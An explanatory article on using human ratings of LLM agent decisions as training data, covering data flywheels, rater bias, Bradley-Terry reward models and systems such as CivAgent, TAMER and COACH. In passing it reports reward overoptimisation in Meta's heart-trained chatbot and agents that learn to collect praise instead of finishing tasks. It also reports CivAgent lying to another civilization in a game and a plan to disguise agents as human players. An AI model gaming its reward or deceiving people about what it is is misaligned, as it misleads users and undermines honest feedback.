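# Collecting human ratings of LLM agent decisions to build training data: how data flywheels are designed and where the rating biases lie

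## Ratings, feedback loops and the difference between noise and bias

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions in a game or conversation, such as which city to attack, which trade to refuse or what to write next. Developers who want an agent to play better or seem more human often ask users to rate what it did. An action-level rating is a person's score for one decision or reply. A human-likeness rating is a person's score or guess of how much the agent behaves like a human, a quality some papers call anthropomorphism. Developers can use these ratings as training data for the agent's next version or as votes to choose between versions.

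In what developers call a data flywheel, use of a system yields data, the data improve the system, and the better system draws more use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Player* an industry consensus that the flywheel is the gold standard for building agents. Their agent, CivAgent, plays a strategy game whose players can score each of its decisions and how human it seems. Players are plentiful and inexpensive raters, but it is harder to tell whether their scores measure the agent's conduct or something else about the moment of rating.

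### One rating, from the screen to the model

Suppose a player in a turn-based strategy game offers peace to a neighbour run by an agent, and the agent refuses. The refusal comes from the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action. When prompted on screen to rate how reasonable the decision was, the player gives it two out of five.

A score of two is hard to interpret on its own. Refusing peace may be sound with a large army and foolish without one, so the server has to store the score with the action and the state of the game when the agent acted, and preferably also the agent's version and a rater ID. It also helps to record the rater's reasons. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a similar set-up for NVInfo AI, an enterprise assistant. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down and may add a reason, and a pipeline combines their feedback with the data on the response.

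The next step is to filter the ratings. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that the home-rental company Airbnb ran in its customer support. An LLM drafted two replies to a customer's message. A human support worker marked which was better and by how much, whether they would use it, which of the documents behind it were relevant, and what was missing. Forty workers did this in more than 5,000 cases, about eleven a day each, on top of their ordinary work. Human reviewers and a second LLM then checked the ratings against what the workers had sent. The LLM filter removed 14.3% of the examples before the training of the document-search models and 34.5% before the training of the model that writes replies. With the filter, the search models found 70.8% of the relevant documents, compared with 67.0% without it, while the helpfulness of the replies hardly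 changed.

Engineers retrain the agent on the remaining data and test it before they deploy it. At Airbnb, human judges preferred the retrained model's reply in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%, and workers adopted its drafts 4.5% more often. The new loop also cut the time an update took from three months, under the company's earlier offline process, to weeks. These figures compare one retrained system with one baseline, so they cover only one cycle of the flywheel.

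Once deployed, the new version makes decisions that the old one would not have made, and players' ratings of those decisions start the next round. Lambert (2025) stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data work best when they concern outputs of the current family of models, because different models behave differently. Old ratings still have some value. When Zhao and colleagues retrained on a mixture of old and new data, search precision was 8% higher on older cases and 4% higher on recent ones than with new data alone.

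### Four ways a rating can change an agent

**Fine-tuning on well-rated examples** means keeping the situations in which players gave, say, a four or a five, and continuing to train the LLM on them so that similar actions become more likely. The developer leaves out the refusal of peace, which was rated two. The results depend heavily on what counts as well rated. At Airbnb, liking a draft and being willing to send it to a customer were different signals. When Airbnb trained on replies that workers had marked as better or significantly better, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the sources the model cited and those a human cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it also required that the worker had adopted the reply, the scores were 0.718 and 0.137.

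**A reward model and reinforcement learning.** No group of players can score every action an agent tries in training, so a reward model does the scoring. This model is trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate new outputs. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and the training procedure shifts its policy towards those the reward model scored well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the general method as alternating between updating the reward model with new human answers and updating the policy.

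Meta built a system of this kind for its chatbot, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025). The team trained a reward model on a million replies, each labelled by whether the user had put a heart on it. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, so the team raised the share of hearted replies in the training set to 10%. They then trained a chat model on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline. A version with three times that weight received 28% more, but its measured helpfulness fell further. Taken too far, such training leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises but the replies don't get closer to what people want. In Meta's case, the model began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!"

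Rejection sampling combines the two methods. The model generates several outputs, and the developer trains it on the one that the reward model scores highest. Han and colleagues used a version of this with four outputs at a time.

**Retrieval** leaves the LLM unchanged. The system keeps past situations, actions and ratings in a searchable memory, and when a similar situation arises it copies the closest matches into the prompt, the text the LLM reads before it answers. The two out of five rating could be useful in such a memory as a warning, but the evidence for this is thin. Wang and colleagues list retrieval among the uses of human feedback, but the memory they built holds the agent's own reflections on past play, not players' scores.

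**Choosing which version to deploy.** Developers can also use ratings to choose which version to release, without training any version on them. The usual method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the ratings. A reward model can help compare versions beforehand. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score that the reward model gave to replies on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later produced. Han and colleagues recommend using it as one of several checks before a release. If developers build each new set of candidates from the previous winner, the ratings still steer the agent, though more slowly than through training.

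### Scores, pairs and behaviour

The two out of five is an absolute score, which judges one action by itself. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that such a score has no built-in reference point, so raters must keep their own scoring consistent. One player gives a three where another gives a four, and the same player's standard may drift over an evening. A preference pair avoids part of this problem. It consists of two outputs for the same situation and a record of which one the rater preferred, so each output is the reference point for the other. People find comparisons easier to give, and their answers vary less. However, each answer carries little information, because it records that A beat B but not by how much.

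Pairwise comparisons are awkward to collect in games because the player sees only one decision carried out. A developer can pause play to show an alternative, or build pairs from scores. Lambert describes a way to do the latter, which matches the best-rated output for a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This method needs several rated actions for the same position, and positions seldom recur in a long strategy game. Ratings and rankings are also not interchangeable, as Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that the preferences inferred from them disagree significantly, for both human and AI raters.

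The amount of behaviour each rating covers also matters. A single score for a 200-turn match doesn't show which decisions led to it. Rating every action separately solves this problem but is tedious.

Behavioural signals are things users do, without being asked a question, that developers read as feedback, such as playing another round, carrying on a chat or coming back the next day. They are plentiful, but their meaning is uncertain. Somebody who keeps chatting may be enjoying it or may still be waiting for a usable answer. Lambert warns against adopting measures like time on a page or a repeated question without asking how they interact with the setting that produced them. Meta's team checked whether heart reactions were related to continued use. Hearts fall somewhere between a score and a behaviour, since users give them deliberately but unasked. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage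 points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the reward model also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

### From choices to numbers: the Bradley-Terry formula

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each action, and a pile of preference pairs contains only winners and losers. The standard bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden score r and assumes that

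P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater picks A depends on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. It approaches 100% as the lead grows but never reaches it. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

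As Lambert notes, the formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A rater who marks everything down by one point therefore doesn't affect a comparison. The formula also allows for error, because the better output sometimes loses. One common extension multiplies the difference by a number for the rater's reliability. At zero the rater chooses at random, and at high values the rater almost always picks the output with the higher score. However, the formula has no term for raters who all err in the same direction.

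### Noise and bias

Raters often disagree even when they try to rate well. In one project that Kaufmann and colleagues cite, screened and paid raters agreed about 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is label noise, which is random error that averages out as ratings accumulate. Rating bias is error in the same direction across many ratings, so collecting more ratings does not remove it.

Suppose a move would get 60% approval if nobody voted by mistake, and the developer keeps any move that more than half of the players approve. If 20% of votes flip at random because players misclick or rush, 48 of every 60 approvals remain and 8 of every 40 disapprovals become approvals, so measured approval falls to 56%. The margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to six, and the developer needs nearly three times as many votes to be equally sure of the result. But approval stays above 50% at any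 flip rate below one half, so given enough votes the developer still keeps the move.

If raters share a bias that lowers approval by 15 points, instead of flipping votes at random, measured approval falls from 60% to 45% and the developer throws out a good move. Collecting 100,000 votes instead of 1,000 reduces the usual margin of sampling error from about three points either way to about a third of a point. It doesn't remove the 15-point bias, so the developer becomes far more confident in the wrong answer.

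The same percentages can represent votes between move A and move B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% for A gives it a score lead of 0.41. The random flips cut the lead to 0.24. The bias turns it into a deficit of 0.20, and reinforcement learning would then push the agent towards B.

A bias can shift the average rating even if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the effect as a product. If a fraction f of the ratings carries a shift δ, the average moves by f × δ, however many ratings there are. The average therefore moves as much when half the players are 30 points too harsh as when all of them are 15 points too harsh. Training can magnify even small shifts. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the ratings carry a 15-point shift, which moves an even split to 53% and opens a gap of 0.12 in the reward model's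 scores. Developers normally penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of the favoured output grow by a factor of exp(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of that penalty. With a λ of 0.1, the gap of 0.12 more than triples the odds. The paper proposes a hypothesis about annotators under strain, and its figures are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

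Quality control offers limited protection against bias because agreement checks catch careless raters but miss raters who share a bias and therefore agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that people who work under the same conditions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand raters provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. This correlation increases the uncertainty but does not change the bias.

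Experiments with deliberately corrupted data mostly fit this picture. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) tested models that combine the scores of several AI judges to predict a human's rating. With random error of up to three points in 30% of the ratings, the models still explained more than half of the variation. Systematic errors hurt more, especially when raters squeezed their scores into a narrow part of the scale. With half the ratings affected in this way, the models explained less than 40% of the variation, though the comparison is rough because the shares of corrupted ratings differ. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found reward models similarly tolerant of random error. With a quarter of the labels randomised, accuracy on a standard test was 80%, close to the result with clean data, and it fell to about chance (53%) only when all the labels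 were random. The exception is that a systematic shift in the labels made no meaningful difference in that study.

A bias that shifts all ratings equally, such as that of a grumpy rater who scores everything low, can leave the order of the outputs intact, which is what a comparison needs. Bias does damage when it favours one kind of action, one kind of agent or one moment of rating over another. In games and chats, this uneven bias may come from the result of the match, tiredness, bored raters leaving, politeness, other people's votes, the agent's flattery, or telling a player that the opponent or partner is an AI (disclosure).

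## CivAgent: players score each decision and the agent's human-likeness

CivAgent's raters are also its opponents, which makes some of these biases likely. Wang and colleagues built the system at Fuxi AI Lab, part of the Chinese games company NetEase, and published it in February 2025. The agent plays in their testbed CivSim, which is a modified version of the open-source strategy game Unciv with a server and data collection tools.

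Unciv is a remake of *Civilization V*. Each player leads a civilization from the ancient era to the information age, founding cities, researching technologies, raising armies and negotiating with rivals. A match runs to hundreds of turns and can take days, so players have trouble finding human opponents. Wang and colleagues saw that players could get an opponent that can negotiate, and researchers could get ratings at little cost in return. They took the idea from citizen-science games such as Foldit, in which 57,000 players helped work out protein structures.

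### What the server records

On an agent's turn, the game requests an action from a separate program, so researchers can change the agent without changing the game. Unciv has no chat function, so the lab built chatbots for its civilizations on Discord, a messaging platform. A player sends the match's ID to an administrative bot, which opens a channel for group discussion and news of the match. Civilizations can also negotiate in private.

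The server collects the save file and the chat every turn. The save file covers the map, units, cities, technologies, treaties and scores, which is enough for a researcher to rebuild the match and recover the position in which an agent acted.

In the README for *CivAgent* (2024), Fuxi AI Lab notifies players that the server collects this material, without personally identifiable data, to improve the AI. The lab adds that the agents run on a free LLM by default and that players can subscribe to GPT-4 for a better game. Two players might therefore rate different models under the same name. The lab does not report whether the server records which model each rating applies to.

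### Two ratings without published questions

Players can rate how rational each AI decision was. Separately, the administrative bot periodically invites them to score how human-like the agents are. Neither the paper nor the README gives the scale, wording or timing of either question. On the paper's checklist, Wang and colleagues marked the item about the full text of participants' instructions as not applicable.

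These details affect what the scores mean. A "rational" decision could be one that helps the agent win, or one that made sense given what the agent knew. "Human-like" could refer to the agent's chat, its strategy or its speed. Scores that a bot collects every ten turns also measure something different from scores it collects once at the end, when players know who won.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) shows how much the form of the question can matter. Fifteen people played against three types of agent and picked the most human-like. Nine chose an agent that planned with an LLM and carried out the plan with reinforcement learning. Five chose an agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, and one chose an agent that followed a behaviour tree, a structure of fixed rules. The LLM agent also had the highest average human-likeness score, but no agent scored above the neutral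 3.0. The forced choice therefore produced a clear winner even though players did not find any of the agents especially human. One participant said the agents felt more human when they seemed to adapt to the participant's play. Players need time to notice such adaptation, so a rating early in a long match could miss it.

### How many decisions there are to rate

Every five turns, CivAgent decides whether to take diplomatic actions, such as declaring war or proposing an alliance, and it can take up to three. For a 250-turn match, the maximum is

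250 / 5 × 3 = 150 actions per agent

and a player who faces three agents could have 450 to rate.

The agents came fairly close to this ceiling in the lab's own tests. The six types of action that Wang and colleagues tabulate total 108 to 130 per agent per match, depending on the agent's version. Three copies of the most advanced version would take about 320. The ceiling also excludes replies to proposals. In these all-agent matches, each agent received about 100 proposals on average, each of which needed an answer.

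At ten seconds each, 450 ratings would take 75 minutes, not allowing for fatigue. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) describes a Tencent shooter in which players gave spoken orders to AI teammates and marked the results with a thumbs up or down. A session yielded 10 to 30 data points, and 100 sessions yielded 2,550. CivAgent's maximum per match is at least 15 times the number from one of these sessions. The shooter's players also had an easier task, because they knew what they had ordered and could see whether the teammate did it. Professional annotators then reviewed the failures and supplied the correct response, and the team used the results as test data.

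CivAgent's players do not have to rate every decision, and they will probably rate those that surprised or hurt them more often than routine ones. To reduce this bias, the server could instead ask about a random tenth of the actions, at most 45 per match.

However, a randomly sampled decision may be secret. If two agents form an alliance in a private chat, asking a third player to rate it would reveal the alliance. If the agents spread their actions evenly over the other civilizations, only about a third of those actions, or 150 at most, would involve the human player directly. The server could ask about the rest after the match, but by then the player knows the result and may judge each decision by it.

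### Rome refuses Egypt: the rater as a rival

Wang and colleagues describe one turn of a match in which CivAgent plays Rome. Egypt, which is at war with Greece, offers Rome a research agreement. Egypt has the highest technology score in the match, 37 against Rome's 28. The agent refuses, reasoning that such an advanced civilization has little need of Rome's help and may be trying to draw Rome into the war.

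In the same turn, the agent accepts Greece's offer of friendship and declares war on the isolated Aztecs. It also sends Egypt a friendly message and falsely tells Greece that Egypt had asked for Rome's help against the Aztecs. Greece believes this and sends help. The Aztecs soon fall, and Rome grows stronger.

Whether the refusal was rational depends partly on what the agreement was worth. CivFanatics' *Research Agreements (BNW)*, a players' guide to *Civilization V*, explains that both partners pay gold and, after 30 turns, receive the same amount of research:

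research gained = 50% × min(a, b) / 3

Here a and b are the research each partner produced over those 30 turns, and certain bonuses can raise the 50%. If Egypt produces 6,000 points and Rome 3,000, each receives 500, which is worth five turns of research to Rome but only two and a half to Egypt. War between the partners cancels the deal, but a player can sometimes keep agreements with both sides of a war it isn't part of. If CivSim follows the same rules and Rome was the slower researcher, Rome had more to gain than Egypt relative to its output. In that case, the agent's suspicion looks excessive, although a deal with Egypt might have made Greece harder to win over.

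Suppose people were playing Egypt and Greece, and each scored the refusal out of five. The scores below are invented.

Egypt's player wanted the research and cannot see Rome's plan to attack the Aztecs. If the offer was honest, Rome's refusal looks paranoid, and the player gives it a two. If the offer was a trap, the player knows Rome guessed correctly. A fair-minded player would give the refusal a five, but an annoyed one might still give it a two.

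Greece's player is glad that an enemy has lost a partner and gives a five. This assumes the player hears about the refusal, but the offer may have been private, and Rome's account of Egypt's diplomacy was false.

A neutral observer with the save file can see all four positions and has no stake in the result. This observer might give a three, because Rome passed up useful research to avoid a risk that may not have existed. The observer could also check the agent's other claims, such as that its army was far superior to the Aztecs', when its military score was only 17% higher. But to judge the decision fairly, the observer has to set aside what Rome didn't know.

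The player most likely to rate a refusal is the one who received it, so refusals would be scored mainly by people whose offers had failed, and acceptances by people who had got what they wanted. An agent trained on these biased scores would learn to agree to its rivals' proposals even when they hurt its chances of winning. If players on both sides rated every refusal, their interests might roughly cancel out over many matches.

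Nobody has measured this effect in CivAgent, but researchers could test for it by storing which civilization each rater played and using the save file to find out whether that civilization was the agent's ally, its enemy or the target of the decision. If scores differed sharply between these groups, spectators without a stake could rate a sample of the same decisions for comparison.

### Two automatic ways to score a decision

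CivAgent can also score its decisions without human raters. The effects of diplomacy often appear many turns later, so Wang and colleagues designed two methods for judging an action retrospectively.

After a match ends, the "rearview mirror" method cuts the log into segments at key actions such as declarations of war. An LLM then scores each segment based on what the agent did, how the position had changed by the end of the segment, and the final result of the match. The agent writes a lesson from this and stores it in memory for later matches.

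The simulator method picks important decisions from the log, rebuilds the position before each one, and plays the game forward with different choices. The simulator runs about ten turns per second. It uses Unciv's built-in, rule-based AI to play the civilizations, and it can keep diplomatic relations fixed so that new wars don't disturb the comparison.

Neither method relies on a rival with a stake in the result, but each has a weakness. In the Roman case, the rearview mirror would attribute part of the later success to the refusal and so probably favour it, although the lie to Greece and the conquest of the Aztecs probably contributed more. Simulation isolates the choice better. But with relations fixed, Egypt cannot take offence and Greece cannot change sides, so the simulator would mostly compare Rome with and without the extra research and would probably favour the agreement.

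Both methods also need a measure of success. CivSim's overall score gives 4 points for each technology and 0.1 for each unit of military strength, so one technology counts as much as 40 units of strength. If this formula uses Rome's military score of 4,733, the army accounts for 473 of Rome's 1,027 points.

In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that the in-game score in *Civilization V* strongly favours conquest. It predicts the winner reasonably well in games won by conquest, but poorly in games won through science, culture or diplomacy. This matters less in CivSim, where Wang and colleagues made conquest the only way to win.

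*CivBench* replaces the score with models that estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn, from features such as technology, economy and military strength. Chen and colleagues used the estimates to compare LLMs over whole games. A developer could also score a decision by the change in the player's chances after it. However, each estimate uses data from only one turn, so it can fail to reflect how a war is developing.

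### The tests used no human ratings

Wang and colleagues tested four versions of CivAgent against one another in 50 matches of up to 250 turns, all using GPT-3.5. The simplest version, which used a single prompt, had an average score of 17.6. Splitting its decisions into steps raised the average to 18.2, adding the simulator raised it to 24.9, and adding reflection on past matches raised it to 39.2. The averages sum to 99.9, so they appear to be percentage shares of the combined score.

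Wang and colleagues left human evaluators out of this test to make the results easier to reproduce, and scored the matches with the game's own numbers. The gain from 17.6 to 39.2 is evidence that the simulator and the reflection help, but it doesn't measure the value of players' feedback.

The test also had no outside opponent. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Vox Deorum* that the agents played under simplified rules, took only diplomatic actions, and never faced a human or the built-in AI in the full game. They conclude that it is unclear whether the approach can handle a complete game. Wang and colleagues did include human experts in two smaller tests, of negotiation and deception, but as players, not raters.

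The evidence about human feedback comes from an internal trial with about a hundred players, which Wang and colleagues present as proof that a low-cost data flywheel is feasible. They do not report how many ratings the players gave, how far the players agreed, or how the agent scored. They also list the lack of experiments on using human feedback to improve the agent as a limitation. The trial is therefore evidence that players will take part, but not that their ratings improve the agent.

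Wang and colleagues appear to have published no follow-up that fills this gap. The preprint page still has only the first version, with a note that NeurIPS 2024 did not accept it. Later work on the same kind of game has relied on automatic measures. For *Vox Deorum*, Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete games in which LLMs set the strategy and the built-in AI carried it out. The LLMs' win rates were statistically tied with those of the built-in AI playing alone.

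### The plan to disguise the agents

CivAgent's players know they are facing AI because they join the server for that purpose. A player who knows that Rome is an AI may rate it based on that fact rather than on its conduct, an effect researchers have studied in other games and chats. Wang and colleagues plan to make future agents pose as human players, for instance through their usernames, to reduce bias in the data.

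A human username would not be enough to disguise the agent, because the rating question reveals it. If the bot asks how human-like the agent playing Rome was, the player learns that Rome is an agent. To avoid this, the bot would have to ask the same question about every opponent, and some opponents would have to be people. The human opponents' scores would also provide a baseline. An agent's average of 3.5 out of five is impressive if human opponents average 3.6, but much less so if they average 4.8. However, matches with several humans are hard to arrange, which is why the lab built CivAgent. CivAgent's speed could also give it away, since it adds only about five seconds to a turn, while a human may take several minutes.

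The disguise also raises a question of consent. The project provides consent forms for data collection, but players who agree to have their chats logged have not necessarily agreed to be misled about who they are chatting with. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this, and they state on the paper's checklist that their method has no negative social impacts. One compromise would be to tell players before the match that some opponents may be AI, and to reveal which ones only after the players submit their ratings.

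## Training an agent from ratings of its individual moves

Researchers trained agents on people's scores for single actions long before CivAgent collected them. The best-known systems are TAMER (2009), COACH (2017) and DeepMind's Playhouse agents (2022). None of them used an LLM. Unlike CivAgent's players, their raters were trainers or annotators with no stake in seeing the agent lose. The systems differ mainly in how their designers interpreted a score.

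### TAMER: predict the score and pick the highest

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns from these presses a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the trainer would give to action a in situation s. At each move, the agent takes the available action with the highest predicted score.

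After each press, the program compares the actual score h with the prediction and corrects part of the error. In the simplest case, with a separate prediction for each action in each situation, the rule is

new prediction = old prediction + step size × (h − old prediction)

Knox and Stone's model based its predictions on features of the situation, so a score for one position also changed the predictions for similar ones. The program made no changes when the trainer didn't press anything, because the trainer might have looked away or might have been satisfied.

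A TAMER agent doesn't plan ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive only at the end of a game, and the algorithm has to work out which earlier moves contributed to it. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects, so the agent can treat each score as a rating of the move itself. The agent therefore relies on the trainer's foresight, and a trainer who misjudges where a move leads will teach it to prefer the wrong moves.

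The remaining problem is to find the move that the trainer meant. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could score each placement. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to reach the top, and it acted about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a trainer reacted, the car had made several more moves. Knox and Stone therefore spread each score over the recent moves, in proportion to the chance that each was the target. For Mountain Car, they assumed a reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as a move ends, the credit works out as follows:

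| When the move took place | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s before the press | none | 0% |
| 0.15–0.30 s before | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 s before | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The latest move gets nothing, because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers' agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. One earlier learning method cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent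 further.

### More praise than blame

TAMER treats scores purely as evaluation, although an earlier experiment had found that people also use them for other purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and they earned $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie then baked alone.

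On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so her progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treated her as a pupil who needed encouragement, and some participants said they believed she would learn better from praise. People may also have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

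Participants also used rewards as hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf, presumably to get Sophie to pick it up. The learning algorithm could not use a reward as advice about the next step. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page, agents designed around such habits learned faster in later versions of the game.

How much harm the extra praise does depends on the algorithm. An agent that adds up rewards over time, as Sophie did, may learn to collect praise instead of finishing the task. If a trainer gives +1 whenever the robot picks up a spoon and stays silent when it puts the spoon down, repeating the two actions can earn more than baking a cake. TAMER avoids this loop because it doesn't add up future scores, but it can get stuck on a mediocre move. If predictions start at zero and a kind trainer gives that move +0.2, it ranks above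 everything the agent hasn't tried, so the agent keeps choosing it until the trainer objects. Similarly, when a developer fine-tunes on every action rated four or five, generous raters let mediocre actions into the training data.

### COACH: the same step, scored differently

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they did not test this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

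The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant learned in advance which kind of dog they had and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Its first step was therefore identical for everyone, but the scores were not:

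| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a score resembles what reinforcement learning calls an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy from s onwards. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 1 and 2. The alright route then has an advantage of +1 for a dog that usually takes the bad one, 0 for a dog that usually takes the alright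 one, and −1 for a dog that usually takes the good one.

The experiment's results fit this model only loosely. The model predicts a score of about zero for the dog whose behaviour had not changed, but that dog got the lowest mean score, although its scores did not differ significantly from those of the formerly good dog. Perhaps people also punish a failure to improve. The evidence that scores depend on past behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for this model.

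MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Instead of predicting scores, it uses each score f to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine it. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the update larger for rare actions, which compensates for how seldom they are chosen.

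This rule can tolerate a generous trainer who adds the same amount to the score of every action in a situation, because the effects of the extra praise cancel out on average, but praise that favours certain actions does not cancel. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH settles on a stable policy if trainers' scores equal the advantage exactly. The people training the dog did not meet that condition.

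COACH also handles the delay between an action and its score differently from TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They credited each score to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before, and gave older actions a share that shrank with age. With an ordinary score of +1 or −1, an action one second older got about a fifth as much credit. With a special score of +4, an action a minute older still got more than four-fifths as much, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence. The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but its trainer was one of the researchers, so the test is weak evidence of how well COACH works with untrained users.

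### When a mastered move stops earning points

Suppose an agent in a strategy game has to choose between fortifying a border city and raiding a neighbour. Fortifying is better, and the player rates it +1 the first four times. By the fifth time it is routine, so the player rates it 0, meaning "as expected". Raiding has a predicted score of 0.5 from earlier play.

The table compares two ways of learning from these scores. In the third column, the agent treats the score as a fixed property of the move and uses TAMER's rule with a step size of 0.5. In the last column, the agent starts with a 50% chance of choosing each move and uses COACH's update with α = 1.

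| Time the agent fortifies | Player's score | Predicted score for fortifying | Chance of fortifying under COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +1 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 2nd | +1 | 0.75 | 71% |
| 3rd | +1 | 0.88 | 76% |
| 4th | +1 | 0.94 | 80% |
| 5th | 0 | 0.47 | 80% |

After the fifth score, the predicted score for fortifying drops below the 0.5 predicted for raiding. The first agent stops choosing the better move because the player has come to expect it, while the COACH agent keeps what it has learned.

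Knox and Stone's own program would have treated the zero as silence and ignored it, but weaker praise can cause the same failure. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train their robot to stay still near a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted score for staying.

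In a data flywheel, this problem could spread across versions of an agent. Players might give a shrewd refusal five out of five when the agent is new, but only three once every version does it. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn a mixture of the two standards. An improved version might also score no higher than its predecessor because regular players expect more. An A/B test among players with similar experience of the agent would compare the versions more fairly.

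*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains agents from live human scores but does not use LLMs. It converts the scores into preference pairs, comparing only moments within a short time window to limit how far a rater's standard can drift between them. It then combines reward models from several raters to reduce individual biases.

### Playhouse: marking progress in recordings

DeepMind asked raters about changes within a single episode. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja et al., 2022) used the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home where one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, follows or answers them. The team first trained a solver to imitate recordings of people, then had people act as setters in five-minute episodes with it.

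Raters later watched recordings from the solver's point of view and could move back and forth through them. They placed a positive mark where the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward it, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters would mark picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. Because raters marked the exact moment, the team did not have to guess at their reaction times. The raters placed 5.1 million marks in 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode.

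Abramson and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments in the same episode. They didn't ask raters to compare whole episodes, because open-ended episodes with different rooms, tasks and conversations are too dissimilar. Their reward model gives each moment t a value U(t), based on everything the solver has seen and heard so far. If there are only positive marks between two moments, training pushes the later value above the earlier one. If there are only negative marks, it pushes the later value below the earlier one, and if there are no marks, it keeps the two values close together. The team excluded pairs with both kinds of mark between them. To supply more examples of failure, they also paired some recordings with the wrong instruction or answer.

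The reward for a step is the change in value:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

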